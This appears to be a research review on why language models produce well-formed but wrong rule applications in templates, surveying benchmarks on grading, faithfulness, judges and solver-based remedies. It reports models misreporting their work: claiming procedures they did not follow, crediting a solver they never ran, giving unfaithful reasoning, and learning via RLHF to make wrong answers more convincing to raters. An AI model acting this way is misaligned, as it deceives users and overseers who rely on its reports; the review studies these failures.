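| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

One of the factual changes turned a claim that a condition always holds into a claim that it never does. That is close to reversing an exception, yet such changes drew a far smaller penalty than a sarcastic tone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the factual error only part of it. But one wrong fact can make a payment decision wrong, so a 13% penalty is a weak incentive to get that fact right.

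Preferences like these can change which models look best. Feuer and colleagues describe a small fine-tuned model that a model judge ranked above GPT-4 because it gave long, polite, lecturing answers to everything. They also found that the judge's ranking of eight leading models had a correlation of 0.81 with a ranking based on human votes, but only 0.40 with HELM, a set of tests with known answers. People and model judges may therefore share some preferences.

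All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less influenced by form and tone. Judging a finished model also differs from scoring answers during training, although Pyatkin and colleagues' reward model shows that developers use such general scores in training too.

### Why guessing pays

A model may also fill a field with a confident guess because guessing has earned it a better score than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and testing encourage this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty.

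In the version of the travel claim where the conference list is missing, a field records whether the hotel is on the list. The permitted entries are "yes", "no" and "insufficient evidence". The model assigns a 60% probability to "no". The person marking the test has the list and knows whether the hotel is on it.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses p points and "insufficient evidence" earns nothing, the expected score for a guess is:

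expected score = c − (1 − c) × p

Here c is the probability that the guess is right. Guessing pays whenever c is greater than p ÷ (1 + p).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (p) | Expected score for guessing "no" | Score for "insufficient evidence" | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 75% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess however unsure it is. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change how they score uncertainty, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

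*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests, including IFEval, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It found one exception, WildBench, which scores real conversations on a 10-point scale. But even WildBench's scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" should score lower than a fair answer with small fabrications.

Tripathi and colleagues' results show how much the choice of scoring can matter:

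| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with 1 point off for each hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 9% | 7% | **83** | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 82% | 3% | 15% | 82 | **79** |

DeepSeek-R1 scores slightly higher if only correct answers count, although it hallucinated three times as often. A developer who trusted that score would choose the model that guesses more. However, Tripathi and colleagues found that o4-mini declined 16% of the queries, including many it could easily have answered.

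This explanation fits missing information much better than misapplied rules. When all four travel documents are in the prompt, the model has all the information it needs. If it overlooks the amendment, it may assign high confidence to the $200 limit, and a penalty for wrong answers won't make it enter "insufficient evidence". The penalty would help only if the model detected some sign that it might have missed something.

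The incentive also doesn't affect every model equally. In Usman's social media test, GPT-5.5 always reported missing evidence when the schema allowed it, and the Claude models differed in how they handled the same required fields. A model can evidently keep the ability to decline through training, though these results don't show which part of the training preserved it.

### How a wrong answer becomes more convincing

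Training on human ratings could make errors harder to see, which would be worse than leaving them in place. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If a wrong answer looks right and people can't tell that it's wrong, they will rate it as highly as a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models could learn to convince people of wrong answers in ordinary training, without any reward designed to cause it. The researchers had people judge whether a model's answers were right, before and after RLHF, and compared those judgments with the true answers.

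In the programming task, models after RLHF wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the human evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people usually look for. Training was more effective at removing the errors people could find than at removing errors in general.

The same thing could happen with a travel template. Raters who check the multiplication but don't open the amendment would mark down arithmetic mistakes and accept the wrong limit. After enough training, the model would get the arithmetic right nearly every time but still use the wrong limit. This is an extrapolation from programs to templates, but the effect requires only that raters check some things and not others. The model need not intend to deceive.

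#### Stated confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 answers it marks as 90% certain should be correct. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, models systematically overestimate their chances of being right. The paper connects this to reward models, which can favour confident, fluent answers over accurate ones.

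An assured tone is also easy to teach by example. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of the training answers themselves and tried to give them all the same helpful tone. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models learned to sound as confident as ChatGPT but remained weak on facts. Neither team asked the models to state how sure they were, so these results concern tone and don't measure calibration.

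A format check gives the same score to "low", "medium" and "high" in a "confidence" field. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, "high" will score better whether or not the answer is right. Only a reward that checks the entry against the answer's correctness would teach the model to use the field properly.

Training isn't the only influence on stated confidence, since irrelevant text in the prompt also raised Qwen3-32B's confidence in Rodionov and colleagues' experiment.

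### When habits override instructions

If training gives models strong habits, they should struggle with instructions that go against those habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The questions include requests for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs, code without comments, and wrong answers to easy questions.

The best model, o3 with high reasoning effort, scored about 76% in both languages. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but 15th on this test, so a model that follows ordinary format instructions well may not follow unusual ones well.

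One type of question closely resembles a template without an escape value. A factory has two workshops that make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to say how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good response points out that none of them is right. Here are some of the English results:

| Model | Questions with no correct option | All types of question |
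|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 60.0% | 73.7% |
| o3, high effort | 56.7% | 75.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 34.8% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 5.9% | 54.2% |

*Inverse IFEval* concludes that reasoning helps models overcome their habits, and the overall scores support this. But on questions with no correct option, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did far worse than the one without reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-30B also did worse with reasoning, as did both models in Chinese. Perhaps reasoning models have had more practice at problems that always have an answer. The two versions may differ in other ways, though, and the benchmark doesn't test the cause.

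A model that picks 1,519 televisions may well enter "no" for a hotel when it hasn't been given the conference list. In the television question, however, the model could object in ordinary prose, so some models that did well on this test could still fail with a strict template.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about where the habits come from. The researchers chose the questions after studying common fine-tuning data, but they didn't train models on different data to see whether the habits changed. Some failures may also be due to the difficulty of the task rather than habit. For example, getting exactly five out of ten questions wrong requires careful counting as well as giving wrong answers on purpose.

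A structured format may even help a model avoid a bad habit. *Structured Outputs in Prompt Engineering* (Ye, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains on the same benchmark with structured inputs and outputs. A field containing the question "Is any of the options correct?" could plausibly prompt a check that the model would otherwise skip. A template can therefore counter or reinforce a bad habit, depending on what its fields require.

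### Which links to templates have researchers tested?

Yao and colleagues tested whether rewards for form improve form alone, and Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether such rewards can harm the rest of an answer. Both studies used required formats, so they provide some direct support for the link between training and well-formed wrong answers. The studies of graders' preferences and of scoring that rewards guessing used ordinary answers, so applying their findings to templates is an inference.

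The argument is entirely an inference when it is applied to several documents. Training plausibly does little to teach models to find the controlling document, because a grader has to read every document to check whether the model found the right one. But models could also fail at this because it is hard, even after training that rewards only correct decisions.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would write many claims like the travel claim, each with a known payment, and train two copies of the same model on them. They would reward one copy for any valid template and the other only for a valid template with the right payment. They would then test both copies on new claims, with the rules either merged into one policy or spread over several documents.

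If the reward causes the errors, the second copy should make far fewer of them on the separate documents. If both copies do well with the merged policy but equally badly with the separate documents, the cause is more likely the difficulty of combining the documents.

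## Can a reader or a checker tell from the completed template that the rule was misapplied?

A reader or checker usually can't tell from the template alone. A reader who also has the documents can catch a wrong rule by checking the *stated grounds*, the rules, conditions and evidence the answer gives as its justification. But that means redoing much of the work, and models that check other models' answers miss many of these errors.

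A filled "rule applied" field doesn't show that the model applied the right rule. For a $150 room, the old limit and the correct one lead to the same payment, so a checker who compares only payments with an answer key would accept a template that names either limit. The error would go unnoticed until someone claimed for a more expensive room.

A model may give correct grounds for an answer it reached another way. For example, it might arrive at $480 because a similar claim in the prompt paid that amount, then write a sound explanation. The explanation would satisfy an auditor but would be a poor guide to how the model will decide the next claim.

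| What to find out | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Are all the fields present? | The schema |
| Do the stated grounds match the documents? | The documents |
| Do they include everything that matters? | A list of the grounds that a full answer requires |
| Did the model take the steps it reports? | A log of its actions |
| Did the stated grounds produce the answer? | More runs, with the reasoning altered |

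### Right decisions with missing grounds

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models reach the right decision without properly justifying it. In one of its examples, two responses correctly reject a claim, so their decision fields would be identical. But one rejects it for missing a deadline that a valid waiver had lifted, while the other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage.

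The benchmark has 452 cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. Six open models answered each version of each case 16 times, giving 86,784 responses. GPT-5.6 Sol then extracted the grounds from each reasoning trace, and a program checked them against a reference on five points. The last column shows how each check applies to the travel claim.

| Check | What the response must do | A failure in the travel claim |
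|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Base each judgement on the rule that governs it | Takes the limit from A instead of B |
| Condition | Judge every required condition correctly | Never considers the conference list |
| Evidence | Support each judgement with the right facts | Uses the booking date to show that the claim was in time |
| Aggregation | Combine the judgements as the rules prescribe | Finds that the $160 limit applies, then approves the full price |
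| Outcome | Reach the right decision | Pays $570 |

A response has complete grounds only if it passes all five checks. These are the results, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Right decisions | Responses with complete grounds | Right decisions with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
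| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |

On average across the models, 40.2% of right decisions had incomplete grounds (last column). Dropping the aggregation check lowers the average only to 35.7%, so the models weren't failing just because they left out the final step of the argument.

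The standard is strict, however, because a response must cover all the required grounds even if fewer would justify the decision. In the waiver example, a response that cited only the lack of coverage would have a valid reason for rejecting the claim, but it would probably fail for not mentioning the waiver. The prompts also didn't always ask for every ground.

Still, many of the failures were real mistakes. Of the 4,187 correct decisions with incomplete grounds in the test set, 1,237 included a wrong judgement about a condition, and 391 left a condition out.

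The automatic labels also make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. People reviewed 360 responses and agreed with 84.2% of the labels. They agreed with 92.7% of the "complete" labels, but the program gave that label to only 78.5% of the responses they considered complete. If those rates held for all the responses, about 30% of right decisions would have incomplete grounds, instead of 40%. This estimate is rough because the reviewers' sample wasn't random.

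In Zhao and colleagues' contract and basketball cases, placing the relevant passages inside longer documents also lowered the share of responses with complete grounds, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Adding a few similar but irrelevant passages made almost no difference.

All six models are open, and most are fairly small, but a leading model can have the same problem. In Al-Negheimish and colleagues' logic test, GPT-5.5 often correctly judged a statement unprovable but identified the wrong missing fact.

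### Can another model spot the gap?

A company could have a second model check each answer before anyone uses it. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 existing evaluators (14 model judges and three reward models). Each evaluator saw the case, the reasoning trace and the decision, but not the reference grounds.

The evaluators were compared using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen response with complete grounds higher than one with incomplete grounds, counting ties as half. Suppose two complete responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The complete response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for random scoring.

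GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2% on a mixture of right and wrong decisions, the highest of the 17 evaluators. It scored 53.4% on right decisions alone, so it had mostly been detecting wrong decisions. The small Qwen3.5-4B scored highest on right decisions, at 57.7%.

Part of this poor performance arises because the judges' instructions allowed harmless omissions and the labels did not, so a judge could follow its instructions and still be marked wrong. The researchers also planned the analysis of right decisions only after seeing the results for the full mixture. The scores therefore show that a general request to check the reasoning is a weak test of whether the grounds are complete, but not that model judges can't recognize a misapplied rule.

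Training on the missing grounds helped. Zhao and colleagues trained three reward models from Qwen3.5-9B and tested them on right decisions:

| What the reward model saw | What it learned to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The case and the decision | Whether the decision was right | 51.9% |
| The case, the reasoning trace and the decision | Whether the decision was right | 58.9% |
| The case, the reasoning trace and the decision | Whether the grounds were complete | 69.2% |

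The last two had the same inputs and training examples, so the 10-point difference comes from what they learned to predict. Even the best reward model flagged only 33.6% of the correct decisions with incomplete grounds, and it wrongly flagged about 16% of those with complete grounds. Out of 100 correct decisions with the same mix as the test, it would flag about 22, and only about 12 of those would have incomplete grounds.

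The benefit was smaller when the reward models chose the best of 16 responses. The model trained on complete grounds chose a response with complete grounds 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on the same inputs but only on whether decisions were right. Random choice would have given 51.0%.

A reader of a finished template may have less evidence than these evaluators, which saw the whole reasoning trace, because a template usually has room for only a short explanation. A judge may also favour a well-written explanation.

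### When the list of amendments has a gap

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether LLM judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document, a narrower skill that matters for the travel claim. Its cases come from RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. The publisher records which RFC replaces which, so the researchers didn't need to write their own answer key.

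For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document and three correct answers for comparison:

| The answer cites | Correct? | Which careless judge it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The old document, after its replacement | No | One that doesn't notice replacements |
| The new document, on the same date | Yes | One that objects to everything |
| The old document, before its replacement | Yes | One that objects to old documents whatever the date |
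| A different document that a newer one updates but doesn't replace | Yes | One that objects whenever a newer document exists |

The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. They got credit for catching a wrong citation only if they gave the right reason. When they also had an accurate record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong citations, as a simple lookup would have done.

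The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 resulting wrong citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record presented as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
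| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it still had both documents. In 75 of the 77 misses with the "in force" wording, the judge raised no objection. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half of the record, though the two halves overlapped.

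Presenting the record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, largely restored the performance of the three commercial models but also brought back their false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated, the same number as with no record. It had flagged none of them when the record appeared authoritative. The researchers think the warning made judges rely on the texts again instead of weighing the record against them.

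The judges' reply format explains some of the errors they didn't report. They had to choose their reasons from a fixed list that had no entry for a conflict between the record and the documents. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 wrong citations, and no other judge used it more than three times. A checker that reports its findings in a template can therefore have the same problem as a model that fills in a closed list with no option for cases that don't fit.

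The judges may also have relied on how similar the documents looked. Every updated document they wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer document. Some of those flags were defensible, because the newer document introduced a new version of the same protocol.

The travel claim is harder in one respect because the judge would have to decide which document governs each point. Document B changes only some of A's provisions, and the rest remain in force. This study tested only the replacement of whole documents.

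### Did the model take the steps it reports?

Some templates have a field for how the model did the work, such as which documents it checked. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models promised to do with logs of the tools they used. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the model agrees to a procedure minus the share in which it follows that procedure.

Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure for reading 50 files in all ten sessions, but each time it read them in a batch instead of one at a time. The other five models also never followed the procedure in this condition.

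The design makes this result hard to interpret. Shin summarizes the prompt in this condition as "check these files". If the model received only that request, reading the files in a batch broke no instruction. Elsewhere the task is described as reading each file individually, so the model may have received that instruction too, but the main account of the experiment leaves this unclear. When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time.

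The results for that explicit ban are better evidence of a problem. GPT-4o never complied and Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, while the other four models complied at least 90% of the time. In another task, the models hid personal data before analysing a file, as required, in only 4% of sessions, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. All of these models are now old.

Shin also asked nine volunteers to judge from the text alone whether models had followed the procedure. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied, which is a different mistake from believing a false claim. Their agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.13). Model judges got 40 to 53% right on average, where guessing among the three possible verdicts would get about 33%.

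Shin argues that nobody could ever detect the gap reliably from text, because of a result called the data processing inequality:

I(b; f(y)) ≤ I(b; y)

Here b is what the model did, y is the text it wrote, f(y) is any verdict based on that text, and I measures how much information one thing gives about another. The inequality means that no verdict based on the text can give more information about what the model did than the text itself does. The text can still be useful evidence. If a summary misses an obvious error in the 37th file, for example, the reader has some reason to doubt that the model read that file.

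A checker with access to the log can answer some questions that the text leaves open. If a template lists document B as checked but the log shows that the model never opened it, the entry is false. But a model can open a document and still misapply its rule. In RuleTrek, Qwen3.8-Flash read the rule for the protective spell early on and still got it wrong.

### Did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

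A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Nobody can observe this directly in the text, so Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested it by interfering with the reasoning:

1. The model solves a problem normally.
2. In a second run, the researchers insert a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of its reasoning, and the model continues from there.
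3. Another model, o3, identifies which answer each part of the output supports.

The reasoning counts as faithful if it meets three conditions. In the normal run, the reasoning and answer must agree, or the output must explain why they differ. In the second run, the model's own reasoning must agree with both the inserted argument and the answer, or the output must explain any difference. The insertion must also change either the model's answer or the conclusion of its reasoning.

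In the travel claim, the researchers might insert "The hotel is on the conference list, so the $200 limit applies." The definition would then give these results:

| What the model does next | Payment | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from the false statement | $570 | Yes |
| Ignores it without comment | $480 | No |
| Points out the mistake and returns to its original answer | $480 | No, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed |

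Most users would want the last case, yet it fails under a literal reading of the published definition. The test therefore measures whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and a model can score low partly because of behaviour that makes it more reliable.

Across 12 open models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most of the failures were inconsistencies in the second run. Inconsistencies in the normal run were comparatively rare, so this figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary reasoning traces misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

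Legal questions had the highest rate of faithful reasoning, 70.2%, compared with 28.1% for maths and 24.2% for programming. The legal result is encouraging for templates that apply rules, but it varied by model, from 39.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 91.0% for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The questions also came from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and didn't require models to work out which of several documents governed a case.

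Han and colleagues compared versions of two small models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Faithfulness fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that such rewards mainly score the format and the final answer, so training does little to make the reasoning support the answer. Two models are too few to show that this happens generally.

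Accuracy was also a poor guide to faithfulness. After the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

The main results don't cover leading commercial models, because their providers make it difficult to edit a reasoning trace. A user can run a simpler test by changing a fact in the case. For example, adding the hotel to the conference list should raise the payment in the travel claim from $480 to $570. If the model still gives $480, its answer probably didn't depend on whether the hotel was on the list, even if its explanation mentions the list.

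## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

Letting ordinary software apply the rules has produced the largest measured gains. A language model turns the rules into a program, which applies them the same way to every case. In one study, this raised a model's accuracy on airline fees from 38% to 100%. The method helps much less on some other tasks, and it doesn't address every cause of the error.

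| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model skips an exception or loses an intermediate result | Turn the rules into code and let software apply them | Experts have to check the code |
| The documents are long | Copy out the relevant passages, then answer from those alone | An extra call, and the risk of leaving a passage out |
| One document changes another | Name the controlling document, or merge the documents beforehand | Longer outputs, or a person's time |
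| The template gets in the way of the reasoning | Reason freely first and fill in the template afterwards | A second call, which roughly doubles the tokens |
| A field demands something the documents lack | Permit an escape value | More cases go to a person |
| Training rewarded answers that only looked right | Reward complete grounds as well as right decisions | Someone has to write out the correct grounds |

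Warning the model about the error doesn't reliably reduce it. When Simpson and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.6 about exception chains, its accuracy on the spacecraft law fell.

### How a rule becomes a program

The rules for the travel claim fit into three lines:

- **Deadline:** 90 days if the trip is overseas, otherwise 60.
- **Limit:** $160 if the employee booked on or after 1 March and the hotel is not on the conference list, otherwise $200.
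- **Payment:** nothing if the claim is late, otherwise the number of nights times the room rate or the limit, whichever is lower.

The model also extracts the facts: overseas, booked on 10 March, not on the list, three nights at $190, filed on day 75. A *solver*, software that works out what follows from rules and facts, then returns 3 × $160 = $480. Simpson and colleagues' rule engine works much the same way.

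The model can still make two kinds of error. If it mistranslates the rule by leaving out the word "not", the program will pay $570 on this claim and get every similar claim wrong too. If it misreads a fact and records the hotel as listed, the program will also pay $570, but the error will affect only this claim.

Missing facts cause a subtler problem. Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, normally treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it. If document C were missing, a simple Prolog program would treat the hotel as not on the list and pay $480, with no sign that information was missing. To prevent this, the programmer has to add "unknown" as a separate possibility.

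A mistranslated rule can be hard to notice because the program still runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several programs that a model wrote in January 2024, one of which contained a check that could never fail. The researchers had accepted some of the programs as correct and found the mistakes only while preparing the paper.

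### Writing a new program for each case

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using a model on 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. In the first, the model read the rules and the case and answered directly. In the other two, it wrote a Prolog program for the case, with or without worked examples in the prompt, and a solver ran the program.

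The published results cover only hard cases, 28 to 80 for each type of task. The table shows the scores for OpenAI's o3. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show macro-F1, which averages the scores for the two possible answers so that a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one.

| Task | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
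| Tax amounts | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| Airline fees | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| True-or-false claims about tax | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Immigration appeals | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Housing law | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |

Programs helped greatly with airline fees, but only when the model had examples to follow. They made o3 worse at judging tax claims. The pattern was stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5: with examples, its score rose from 6.2% to 85.8% on airline fees and fell from 70.0 to 28.7 on the tax claims.

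The paper's abstract lists the best scores on the hard cases as 44.4% for tax amounts and 46.6 for housing law, but the full tables show slightly higher scores of 45.8% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 46.8 for GPT-5.1. With so few cases, most of these scores are uncertain by 10 to 15 points or more in either direction.

The selection of tasks also puts programs at a disadvantage. Dou, Brena and colleagues had three models write two programs each for every task, and considered a task hard if at least one of the six programs failed. People then removed the ambiguous tasks. Selecting tasks that models failed when answering directly might have favoured programs instead.

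On the housing questions, o3's direct answers scored 20.8, while random guessing would score about 50 on an even mix of yes and no answers, so o3 must have disagreed with the answer key most of the time. The models may misread these statutes in the same way, or some answers in the key may be wrong. Xiao and Cai found a faulty reference program in this benchmark, though in a tax case.

The researchers also sorted the errors in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. When the models had examples, 97% of the errors in housing law came from using the wrong rule. On tax amounts, 42% came from wrong facts and 31% from wrong rules. All the errors on airline fees were numerical, such as miscounting bags. A solver doesn't correct wrong rules or wrong facts, because it uses whatever the model supplies.

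Programs do have one practical advantage, which is that a crash is easier to catch than a wrong answer such as $570. Programs failed to produce any usable answer more often than direct prompting did, while direct prompting produced more wrong answers.

### Encoding the rules once

A company that applies the same policy to thousands of claims doesn't need a new program for each one. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had a model encode each policy once and then reused the result:

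1. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy into logical rules and writes a schema for the facts those rules need.
2. For each case, a second model fills in the schema. It sees the case but not the policy.
3. A solver applies the rules to the facts.
4. Ordinary software turns the result into a decision, such as a fee in dollars.

The table compares this method with putting the whole policy in the prompt, for the strongest and weakest of the four models tested in step 2.

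| Task | GPT-OSS 120B: policy in prompt | GPT-OSS 120B: solver | Granite-4.1 8B: policy in prompt | Granite-4.1 8B: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball transactions | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The solver made no real difference on workplace conduct, where the rules are simple and the hard part is judging what a message means. On the other three tasks, it also made the models less sensitive to wording. GPT-OSS 120B still got 98% of airline cases right when the researchers reworded them, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone.

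All four models scored exactly 31% on income tax, although one was far smaller than the others. The most likely explanation is a fault in the encoded rules or the surrounding software, which all four shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their encoded policies. The tax problems come from RuleArena. Its answer key has known errors, but too few to explain most of the failures.

The comparison makes the solver look somewhat better than it should. On the three tasks where the solver helped, responses to the full-policy prompts averaged only 25 to 67 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written reasoning. Nair and colleagues also state that writing a program for each case reaches at most 40% on airline fees. That figure matches DeonticBench's result for GPT-5.1 without examples, but with examples, o3 reached 90.8% on the same hard cases.

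The second step is also a template, so a model can fill it in with the correct form but the wrong facts. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a US route, so the solver calculated a charge of $2,249 instead of $2,314. In a tax case, Granite copied $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final result by $1,956.

### Is the gain from the rules or from finding the right passage?

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) separates these two effects better than the other studies. The researchers checked whether seven health insurance plans covered each of 814 medical procedures. They trained a small model to find the passages that decide coverage, had GPT-4.1 turn them into rules, and compared the results with human decisions.

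| Method | Accuracy | Estimated cost for 11,000 procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole plan | 82% | $38,720 |
| GPT-4.1 with the retrieved passages | 92% | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini with the retrieved passages | 94% | $4,840 |
| Encoded rules from the retrieved passages | 87% | $22 |

The encoded rules did better than GPT-4.1 given the whole plan, but GPT-4.1 given the retrieved passages did better than both. In this study, the gain therefore came from finding the right text, and encoding that text as rules lost about 5 points. In 73.5% of the errors, the program used a rule with the wrong logic, often because the model had overlooked a relevant property of the procedure when writing the rule. In the rest, the program had no suitable rule.

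The rules are much cheaper to run because they need no model calls, but the size of the saving is doubtful. At the study's quoted price for GPT-4.1, $3.52 per procedure would buy about 1.8 million input tokens, far more than one insurance plan is likely to contain. The $22 also excludes the $2,680 cost of training the retrieval model and the time about 20 certified medical coders spent labelling its training passages.

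### Testing the program before using it

If a mistranslated rule affects every case, it makes sense to test the program on cases with known answers. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) did this with US tax forms. A model wrote a separate function for each line of a form, and software ran the program on tax returns prepared by people. When a line came out wrong, the model rewrote that line's function. The researchers then tested the finished program on separate returns written by accountants.

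| Model | Returns correct without code, with web search | One-pass translation | General debugging | Line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are the strongest results for any remedy with current models. Most of the improvement for Claude came from testing rather than translation. Line-by-line repair, the method the paper proposes, did worse than general debugging for both Claude models, and GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table that clearly needed line-by-line repair.

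The paper reports that the final test used 51 returns, but its percentages fit 50 returns for the runs without code and 40 for the runs with it. The two sets of runs may therefore not have covered exactly the same returns. Tax forms are also an easy case for this method because the tax authority puts each year's changes into one form and one set of instructions, so nobody has to work out whether an amendment overrides the original.

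A more structured prompt may help a model translate rules into code. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports more reliable Prolog when a single prompt leads the model through four stages, from identifying who does what in a traffic rule to writing the code.

### When the text leaves something unsaid

Many rules rely on assumptions that a human reader supplies without noticing, but a solver uses only what someone has written down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Know Your Limits* on confidentiality agreements, where the task was to decide whether a clause implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither.

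In one example, the clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement limits it to the purposes stated in the agreement. The statement logically follows from the clause only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so the correct label was "neutral", though a lawyer might treat the two as the same.

Using a solver raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 63.1% to 74.5%. It lowered the accuracy of the other four models by about 6 to 23 points, often because their translations left out a needed assumption and the solver returned "neutral". A "neutral" result may be useful when a wrong payment is worse than a delay, but people then have to settle more cases.

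Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes attributed a verdict to the solver without running it. Claude scored 83.0% when it reported the verdict itself, higher than when the solver did. A company that needs to know how the decision was reached should still have its own software run the solver and record the result.

### Naming the controlling document

None of these programs solves the problem of amendments by itself, because someone has to decide which provisions go into the code. Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), in *Inject or Navigate?*, from a company that sells document tools to lawyers, published prompts that address this directly. The prompts tell the model to:

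- resolve references from one document to another;
- let a later amendment override the original wherever the two conflict;
- usually prefer a specific provision to a general one;
- name the controlling document and explain the choice when documents conflict;
- say so in a fixed sentence if the documents don't contain the answer.

To support these instructions, the retrieval system searches an index of the clauses, fetches up to ten, and automatically adds the provisions they refer to. If an amendment and the original cover the same subject, the prompt calls for both.

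The experiment compared this method with giving the model every document. A model judge saw both answers next to a verified reference and rated them equally good on all 18 questions about the documents. With this method, the model wrote its answers from text about 56 times shorter, and the total cost was 25% lower.

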